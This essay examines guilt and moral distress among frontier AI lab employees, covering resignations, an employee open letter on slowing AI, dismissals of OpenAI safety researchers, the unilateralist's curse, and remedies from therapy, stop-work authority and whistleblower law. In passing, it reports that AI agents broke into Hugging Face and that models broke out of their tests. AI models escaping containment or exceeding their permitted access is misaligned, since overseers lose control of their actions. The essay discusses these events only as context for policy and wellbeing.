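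A resignation alone is weak evidence of what somebody believed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* places Chloé Bakalar's departure in a series of exits by OpenAI's safety leaders, but people change jobs for many reasons, including stress. People who leave over safety also do not always leave frontier AI development. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*), and then joined Anthropic.

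The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He observed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses its best critics. In Coxon's case, however, exit and voice reinforced each other. Coxon was fairly junior, and his post gained attention after Hubinger, who was staying, confirmed it. Hubinger might not have said so much that week if Coxon had not resigned.

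### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Coxon and Robinson had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for preparations for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

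The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day of its release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and the software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. By 9 September, nearly 1,400 people had signed. About four fifths of them had done so by the end of the first day, and Coxon's resignation did not prompt a large number of new signatures by 9 September.

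*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories and the comments, made on the first day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The share who signed anonymously, 23.5% (267 people), was lower than in other recent protests. Roughly half the signatories of an earlier letter by Google and OpenAI staff about military uses of AI were anonymous, according to Engadget. The Hill reports that six of the 13 people who signed a 2024 letter against confidentiality agreements withheld their names.

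Signing in July was safer because company leaders agreed. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. This support makes it more surprising that almost a quarter still withheld their names. They may have worried about future employers, customers or publicity, but the list doesn't include their reasons.

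Seventy people added a public comment, but only about four wrote about a responsibility that plausibly fell on themselves or their employer. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, wrote that "Every individual has a responsibility to uphold the right development and use" of AI. Alejandro Xoconostle, also at Meta, called it "our responsibility" to take every potential outcome seriously, and their colleague Klaudia Krawiecka thought that "we owe future generations" a technology deployed with care. Swante Scholz of Google was the most direct, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely.

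None of the 70 expressed guilt or regret about their own work, though several were frightened. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said that AI had sped up his team's work and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society, but he did not discuss whether his team should be held responsible for that.

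The comments can't show that signatories feel no guilt, because people writing to persuade a government have little reason to confess it. Most of the writers discussed races, incentives and coordination, and many looked to governments or to all the labs together to solve the problem. This is roughly the shared forward-looking responsibility that Young described, though it is also a comfortable position for someone who plans to keep doing the work.

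The signatories disagreed on many points. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, while Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at every lab knew the others also wanted to slow down. Gusterson's weapons designers each wrongly believed their colleagues did not think about ethics as they did. A public list of names can quickly correct that kind of mistake.

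### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers at OpenAI, also signed the letter. On 1 October, CBS News reported that the company had dismissed three people (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and destroyed the trust its work requires. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

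The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in public posts. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

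Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about confidential material because he thinks safety requires it, and a company can dismiss him for breaking the rule. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose whatever technical secrets they choose. But he thought the kind of information disclosed mattered a great deal, and OpenAI had not said what kind it was.

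The three also feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about their dismissal had damaged a culture of open disagreement about safety. No one has publicly measured this effect. It could happen even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because employees who don't know which message was unacceptable may send fewer messages of every kind.

A small increase in caution about objecting could have a large effect. In the earlier example, executives delay a release if at least ten of a team's twenty members object. If each member has a 50% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of a delay is 59%. If nervousness reduces each member's chance of objecting to 40%, the chance of a delay falls to 24%.

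### The unilateralist's curse

Employees who consider breaking a rule for the sake of safety have another reason to hesitate. When several people could each take a drastic step alone, the one who most overestimates its value is likely to take it, even if all of them mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

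Suppose a step is a mistake, and each of *n* people independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

| People who could act alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If the five people voted and acted only with a majority, the chance of making the mistake would be about 0.9%. The 41% figure applies if they err independently. If they have all read the same misleading report, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that somebody acts will be closer to 10%.

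The unilateralist's curse applies most clearly to releasing a technology. If five labs each have a model that can help design a virus and four keep theirs private, the fifth can still put its model online, and nobody can take it back. In 1939 Joliot published his results and so ended the attempt to keep the chain reaction secret, regardless of what the other physicists thought. Founding a lab is similar, because one group that is confident enough in its own good judgment can create a new competitor.

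Employees can break with their employer in very different ways. One who leaks a model's files because she thinks the public should have them is making that decision for everyone. One who resigns and publishes her opinion is not, since other people can answer her and nobody has to do what she suggests. Revealing a confidential test result falls somewhere in between, because it might alert the public to a danger and also help criminals find it.

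Silence can also do harm, and the same arithmetic applies. If a warning is justified but each of five people who know of the danger has only a 10% chance of giving it, the chance that nobody speaks is 59%. In companies, this may be a more common problem than unjustified warnings. The calculation behind the unilateralist's curse assumes that people act whenever they think they should, but many of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed thought something was wrong and kept quiet because they needed the job.

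One person can also block a step that ought to happen, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If a warning has to pass through five managers and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly stopping it, it has a 41% chance of never reaching the top. Szilard's petition passed through Compton and Nichols to Groves, and did not reach the president in time.

Whether to give a warning also depends on how bad it is to miss a real danger compared with raising a false alarm. If missing the danger is 20 times as bad, and a warning would prevent the harm, the warning is worth giving whenever the danger has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being real. A mistaken warning to a colleague or a manager does little harm, so the curse is little reason to withhold one, but it is a much better reason not to publish the files.

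Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position talk to the others who could act, or give weight to the others' inaction. Whether the second recommendation applies depends on why the others haven't acted. If four colleagues saw the same evidence and thought disclosure would do harm, the fifth should doubt her own judgment. If they agreed with her but were afraid of losing their jobs, she can infer nothing from their silence about whether she is right.

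### What the letter and the resignations changed

Some effects of Coxon's resignation are easy to trace. Hubinger and Marks wrote their posts in reply to his, and Bengio quoted him in the letter urging safety researchers to leave the labs. Newport, who thinks the fears are unfounded, described the response to the Anthropic employees' statements as a "tsunami of media attention". Coxon probably caused much of this attention, with Hubinger's help.

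His effect on the companies is much less certain. Amodei called for an industry slowdown within days of the resignation, and Altman and Musk agreed. But Amodei had been warning for months that something would probably go wrong with somebody's AI system, and he had signed the July letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Nolan dates that post to the day before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have caused it. Coxon may have made Amodei's call more urgent or won it a larger audience, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it.

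Robinson's essay has the same problem. Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved the launch of its next Astra model that week, but it did so before the essay appeared, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson left two days after the news of the three dismissals, and reports of the departure don't indicate that one led to the other.

The July letter came shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among employees, but both companies were also investigating models that had broken out of their tests, and Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI's pause. The breach would probably have been enough to cause a pause without the letter. Employees' concern did not stop OpenAI from starting, on 28 August, to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

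The letter's influence on the government is even harder to judge. By September the White House was moving towards a voluntary framework for reviewing some models before launch, according to CNN's sources. The 1,400 employees may have contributed to that, but the administration was also hearing from the companies themselves, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a reason for reviews regardless of the letter.

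Employees have had clearer success with a much smaller demand. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and under its exit documents those who refused could lose their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. When Vox reported the terms that May, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises. The complaint was specific, OpenAI could change the document by itself, and it had no other obvious reason to do so that week.

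## What reduces the burden

A safety tester who lies awake over the next model might come to believe, through therapy, that less depends on her than she thought. She might still feel responsible but learn to respond to the feeling differently, so that she can sleep. Or her company might give her the authority to delay the release. Psychologists have run good trials of treatments that correct beliefs, though on patients and veterans rather than engineers. They have hardly measured how having more authority affects people's distress, although authority is the only one of these remedies that could directly keep a dangerous model off the market.

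### Dividing up the responsibility

Cognitive therapists often ask a patient who feels excessively guilty to draw a pie chart of everything that contributed to what happened. Psychology Tools' *Responsibility Pie Chart*, a guide for therapists, traces the idea to Aaron Beck and colleagues, who by 1979 were challenging depressed patients' belief that they were "100 percent" responsible for what had gone wrong. Beck's group also pointed out when patients judged themselves more harshly than they would judge anyone else. Christine Padesky and Dennis Greenberger first used a pie chart to show the shares of responsibility in 1995.

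Hachette's *Overcoming obsessive compulsive disorder* (2025) includes a version of the responsibility pie chart exercise for people who dread something that has not happened. The reader names the event, rates her responsibility for it from 0 to 100%, and lists everything that would contribute to it, including herself. She then divides the pie among these causes, adding her own slice last, and rates her responsibility again.

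Suppose a researcher fears that someone will use her lab's model to cause a catastrophe, and feels 40% responsible. Her pie might look like this:

| Contributor | Share |
|---|---|
| Executives who decide on releases | 25% |
| Rivals and investors who keep the race going | 25% |
| Governments that fail to regulate it | 20% |
| Users who misuse the model | 15% |
| Other researchers | 14% |
| Herself | 1% |

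She may not quite believe the 1% figure, but she will find it hard to go back to 40%. The order matters because people tend to claim too much responsibility until they have thought about what everyone else contributed.

Correcting an inflated sense of responsibility seems to help people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Ladouceur et al. (1996), in *Correction of inflated responsibility in the treatment of obsessive-compulsive disorder*, treated four patients who could not stop checking things. The treatment targeted only the patients' beliefs about responsibility and left out the usual practice of facing a fear without checking. Symptom scores fell by 52% to 100%, and three of the four patients kept their gains six months and a year later.

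Vos, Huibers and Arntz (2012) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Experimental investigation of targeting responsibility versus danger in cognitive therapy*, in which therapists worked on inflated responsibility with 40 patients and on exaggerated ideas of danger with 38 others. Both groups improved a great deal, with no difference between them. Since everyone received therapy, some of the improvement may have come from time or attention.

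The result is still encouraging for AI builders. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the standard exercise of weighing the evidence for a worry doesn't help people who work on catastrophic risks, because they have already weighed it and concluded that the danger is real. The trial suggests that a therapist may help by discussing a builder's part in the danger without disputing how large the danger is.

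The best evidence on guilt comes from Americans who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. *A clinical trial comparing trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy (TrIGR)* (2022) randomly assigned 145 veterans to six sessions of either TrIGR or a comparison therapy. TrIGR therapists helped veterans judge their role in a traumatic event accurately and act on their values again, while veterans in the comparison therapy chose what to talk about. Guilt fell in both groups, but it fell 0.92 standard deviations more with TrIGR. Half of the veterans who received TrIGR no longer had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 14% of the others. Depression improved meaningfully in 54% of the TrIGR group and 27% of the comparison group, but quality of life did not change.

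A later analysis of the same trial, *Changes in guilt cognitions mediate the effect of trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy* (2024), found that changes in the veterans' beliefs about their guilt helped explain their later improvement, but changes in how much they avoided painful reminders did not. This supports the idea that correcting the belief contributes to the improvement. But about 85% of these veterans had post-traumatic stress disorder, whereas few of the people in Greenberg's survey had a clinical disorder, so a researcher who merely sleeps badly has less room to improve.

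### What a slice of 1% leaves out

The slices add up to 100% only because the exercise requires it. As the example of the three labs showed, people's power to prevent a disaster need not add up to 100%.

The researcher's share is also only what remains after she has assigned everyone else's. If she gives the executives 20% instead of 25%, her own share rises from 1% to 6%. If she adds the chip makers to the list, it may fall to zero. Her work is the same in both cases. Taking the 1% literally would not comfort her either, because she would have to answer for 80 million of 8 billion deaths, which is 10,000 times the figure in the earlier example.

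The responsibility pie can correct how responsible someone feels, but it doesn't determine what they have a duty to do. A tester who is the only person to have seen a failed test must report it whether her slice is 1% or 40%. Psychology Tools says the exercise is not meant to absolve anyone of legitimate responsibility. It suggests that some people then list those they hurt and plan how to make amends, as long as they don't use this to punish themselves or to try to fix what can't be undone.

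### Living with what remains

Some guilt remains after every correction, and in *Acceptance and commitment therapy for moral injury*, Borges, Farnsworth and colleagues (2026) think therapists should not try to argue it away. In their example, a veteran returned fire at an enemy fighter who had taken cover behind women and children, and killed a child. Borges and colleagues object to telling him that he made the right decision, because this makes the therapist a judge of what he ought to feel. They are more concerned with what he does about the shame. He avoids his own children because they remind him of the child he killed.

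In acceptance and commitment therapy, the veteran practises staying with his children while he feels ashamed. He comes to see the shame as a sign of how much he cares about protecting children. One exercise asks patients to imagine a tug-of-war with their pain across a deep pit, and then to drop the rope, which frees their hands even though the pain is still there. Similarly, an engineer who has stopped reading incident reports because they upset her would practise reading them while upset, so that she learns about problems she might be able to fix.

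Borges and colleagues tested this version in a pilot trial with 74 veterans. The veterans found it acceptable, and it may have improved how well they functioned, but the full trial is still under way. Acceptance and commitment therapy in general has more evidence behind it. Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 randomised trials in 2015 and found that it worked better than usual care or a waiting list, and about as well as established treatments. For moral injury, *Moral injury prevention and intervention* cites a review that could not identify a best treatment because so many of the studies were poor.

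The Stoics offered similar advice much earlier. Epictetus begins his *Handbook* by separating what is up to us, such as our judgments and choices, from what is not, such as our property and reputation. This division seems to leave no room for outcomes we can influence but not control, which are most of what an AI builder deals with. A Stoic comparison reported by Cicero helps here. An archer does everything he can to shoot straight, but a gust of wind may still carry the arrow wide, so his goal should be to shoot well, though he hopes to hit the target.

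A tester who thinks like the archer will aim to give the executives a warning they cannot misread, and will not count it as her failure if they release the model anyway. She can also misuse the idea by sending a vague email and telling herself the release was never up to her. A good archer whose arrows kept missing would notice and change something. The evidence for Stoic exercises is thin, because it comes mostly from volunteers who report feeling better after a course, with no comparison group.

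People who hold themselves to very high standards often distrust self-compassion. In 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, thought it sounded weak and like letting herself off the hook. Boettcher, a therapist, answered that a person can set her standards wherever she likes and still treat herself decently when she falls short. Boettcher struggles with the belief that any energy left unused at the end of the day is a moral error. Someone who lives by that rule is always barely coping and has nothing in reserve when work gets harder.

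Experiments support Boettcher on this. In 2012 Juliana Breines and Serena Chen asked people to recall something they had done wrong and felt guilty about. Those who then wrote to themselves with kindness and understanding were more eager to make amends and avoid doing it again than those who wrote about their own good qualities. In 2019 Madeleine Ferrari and colleagues combined 27 randomised trials of self-compassion training and found moderate improvements in self-criticism, depression and anxiety.

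In 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), the therapist Tim LeBon says that guilt can be useful, but that shame makes people want to hide, so they don't get help. He sees this in moral perfectionists, who stake their worth on doing the most good they can at every moment and are bound to fail. A tester who is ashamed of having missed a flaw has a strong motive to keep quiet about it.

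AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote the essay series *Replacing Guilt* for people who use guilt to motivate themselves. He compares guilt to a threat, which works only if it rarely has to be carried out. If someone feels guilty every evening and behaves the same way the next day, he argues, the guilt is not working and they should look for what causes the behaviour. He also advises people not to base their mood on the state of the world, since they would then have to be grim for as long as the world was in danger, which helps nobody. Many people in AI safety have found the essays helpful, but nobody seems to have tested them in a trial.

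Greenberg gives similar advice to 80,000 Hours, using a distinction he heard from Stephen Zerfas. "Dirty fuel" is harsh self-criticism, which often produces good work but causes considerable psychological harm. "Clean fuel" includes curiosity, good company and pleasure in doing good. Greenberg doubts that anyone can switch all at once, because people fear they will stop working if they stop berating themselves. He suggests trying other motives on small tasks first.

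He also borrows a question from the psychologist David Burns, who asks patients where they would set a fear if they could control it with a dial. Rodriguez said she would turn hers down a long way, though not to zero. The question is useful because it allows that some fear may be appropriate.

Rethink Wellbeing, a Dutch non-profit, runs peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy for people in effective altruism, and increasingly for people in AI safety. Its staff say the programme can add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. In 2023, the organisation reported a gain of 5 to 9 hours among 42 people who took its eight-week course, and said it planned a randomised trial for 2024.

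The provider produced these figures by comparing participants' own reports before and after the course. People tend to sign up when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway. In the 2023 group, more than half of the gain came from working longer hours, up from 23 a week to 28, and the rest came from participants feeling less impaired while they worked. Five more hours may be a sign of recovery in someone who was managing only 23, but would be a reason for concern in a lab engineer who already works 70.

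Boettcher says that therapy has a large effect compared with no treatment (about 0.8 standard deviations), but the type of therapy predicts little, so people who want individual help need not worry much about which type to choose. Trusting the therapist and feeling understood matter more. Both may be harder for AI builders than for most patients, because some therapists will think their fears absurd and because AI builders can't discuss confidential work freely.

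### More power to act

Removing whatever stops people from acting on their judgment is the obvious remedy for moral distress, but hospitals have rarely tested it. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals* (Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies of programmes meant to reduce moral distress. Thirteen taught staff about ethics or coping, and nine offered discussions or consultations about ethics. Only one mainly tried to prevent the distress at its source, by letting nurses call in palliative-care specialists without waiting for a doctor to do it.

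Of the 32 studies, 21 measured moral distress well enough to show whether it changed. The better designs give only weak grounds for optimism.

| Design | Studies | Found less moral distress |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison group, not randomised | 5 | 1 |
| No comparison group | 12 | 5 |

Eight of the 21 studies found a clear reduction in moral distress, eight found no change, four had mixed results and one found an increase. All the reductions followed teaching, ethics consultation or, in one case, mindfulness. An earlier review, Morley et al. (2021), *Interventions to mitigate moral distress*, also found education promising but concluded that more research was needed. The nurses' new authority did not produce a clear reduction, so there is almost no evidence for the remedy that makes most sense in theory. Lang-Illievich and colleagues point out that such changes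 are difficult to study, and that hospitals may change staffing or rules without measuring moral distress.

Other industries have long given staff the authority to stop work, though this does little good if people expect to be punished for using it. A worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to report a problem, and the line stops if nobody fixes it in time. Many oil and chemical companies let anyone halt a job that looks unsafe. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in April 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent the explosion that killed 11 of them. A survey a few weeks earlier had found that some of the crew feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

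A lab that let its testers stop a release would have to decide how many must agree. Suppose five testers judge a release independently, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to stop a safe model and a 60% chance of wanting to stop a dangerous one.

| Testers needed to stop a release | Chance of stopping a safe model | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99% |
| Two | 8% | 91% |
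| Three | 0.9% | 68% |

If a stop lasts two days and the danger is grave, one tester should be enough to call it. If it lasts a month, requiring two testers to agree avoids most of the needless delays and still catches nine in ten dangerous models. Requiring two also means that no tester has to make the decision alone, something people tend to dislike when others will bear the consequences.

Testers without that power need a safe way to object. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send the person who reported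 the problem monthly updates on their response. Those updates could be a relief to a tester who would otherwise keep wondering whether anyone had read her report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests for those risks qualifies, but an engineer who improves the training data probably does not. California's general whistleblower law does protect any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among those an employee may report to. An employee who is fired despite these protections may have to go to court, which takes time that someone on a work visa may not have.

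Professional codes and oaths can support an engineer by letting her say that her profession forbids what her manager wants. In 1999 Joseph Rotblat endorsed a pledge in which young scientists promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". Hardly anyone at an AI lab intends harm, so the pledge would rule out very little of their work.

Longer codes have not been much more effective in tests. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical problems. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, but the instruction made no detectable difference to their decisions.

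Oaths can affect simple choices. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 people in a game about paying tax. Ten oaths increased honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But the players knew what honesty required, and a tester is often unsure whether a release is wrong. Doctors' codes have force because a licensing body can stop a doctor from practising, whereas nobody needs a licence to train a model.

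People who do the same job at rival companies can also help one another. In the online discussion of Greenberg's survey, a participant from another safety-critical industry described meeting regularly with people at other firms to solve similar technical problems. The participant realised afterwards that not facing a difficult safety issue alone had been a comfort. Such groups can improve safety too. In 1998 American airlines, manufacturers and regulators set out to cut the risk of dying on a commercial flight by 80% in ten years. They reported a fall of 83%, though better aircraft would have brought some of it anyway.

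AI companies have begun to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Informal contact between companies is riskier for employees, as the dispute over Balesni's dismissal from OpenAI suggests. Companies that want their safety staff to talk to safety staff at other companies should write down what they may share.

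### Whether relief makes people passive

If an engineer feels guilty because her company is doing something wrong, helping her feel better may remove the only pressure on the company to stop. The Livermore weapons designers felt largely at ease and continued designing hydrogen bombs. Employers also have a reason to offer meditation classes rather than delay a release.

Experiments support this worry. In eight experiments with more than 1,400 people, published in 2022, Andrew Hafenbrack, Matthew LaPalme and Isabelle Solal found that a short breathing meditation reduced people's guilt and made them less willing to make up for what they had done. Meditation that involved wishing other people well left them more willing to make amends than the breathing meditation did. Whether people make amends therefore seems to depend on how they relieve their guilt. Breathing exercises turn their attention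 away from the person they wronged, whereas the self-compassion exercise in Breines and Chen's experiment kept their attention on what they had done and made them keener to put it right.

The responsibility pie may have a similar drawback. In 2021, Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan combined earlier studies of employees and found that people speak up more when they think they can have an impact. A researcher who concludes that her share of the responsibility is 1% may wrongly decide that her objection counts for only 1% too, when a single objection can decide a close vote.

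The best reply is that exhausted people are bad at keeping things safe. *Moral Distress and Emotional Exhaustion in Healthcare Professionals* combined 14 studies and found a moderate association between the two. *Moral distress among acute mental health nurses* notes that burnout can increase errors in hospitals. In 2018 Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 47 studies of doctors and found that those with burnout had about twice the odds of being involved in a patient-safety incident. Sherf and colleagues found that employees who withheld their concerns tended to be more burnt out. These findings are all correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since making a serious mistake or keeping quiet about one is exhausting.

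Still, a tester who hasn't slept is more likely to miss a flaw, and one close to collapse may not be able to face an argument with an executive. Rest would help both without changing their opinion of the company. This argument applies less to a rested engineer with a justified complaint, who needs someone to deal with the complaint.

*Moral Injury Beyond Burnout* warns clinicians' employers that treating moral injury only as a personal illness medicalises a problem in the organisation, while treating it only as the organisation's failure neglects people who may need clinical care. It concludes that resilience training cannot be the default answer. A British survey of 46,336 workers in 233 organisations also suggests that such training does little. William Fleming reported in 2024 that workers in the survey who had taken part in individual wellbeing programmes were generally no better off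 than colleagues who had not. He did not assign people to the programmes at random, so those who joined may have been worse off to begin with.

An engineer who tries to ease her guilt risks talking herself out of a justified warning. To reduce that risk, before she draws a responsibility pie chart or books a therapist, she can write down anything specific she knows that others need to know, and send it to someone who can act on it. If she has nothing to report or put right, her guilt is unlikely to be protecting anyone. A company that offers counselling can count the safety concerns its staff raise each quarter, without looking at who has seen a counsellor. If the number falls while its models cause just as many incidents, the staff may be calmer, but the company is hearing less about what is going wrong.
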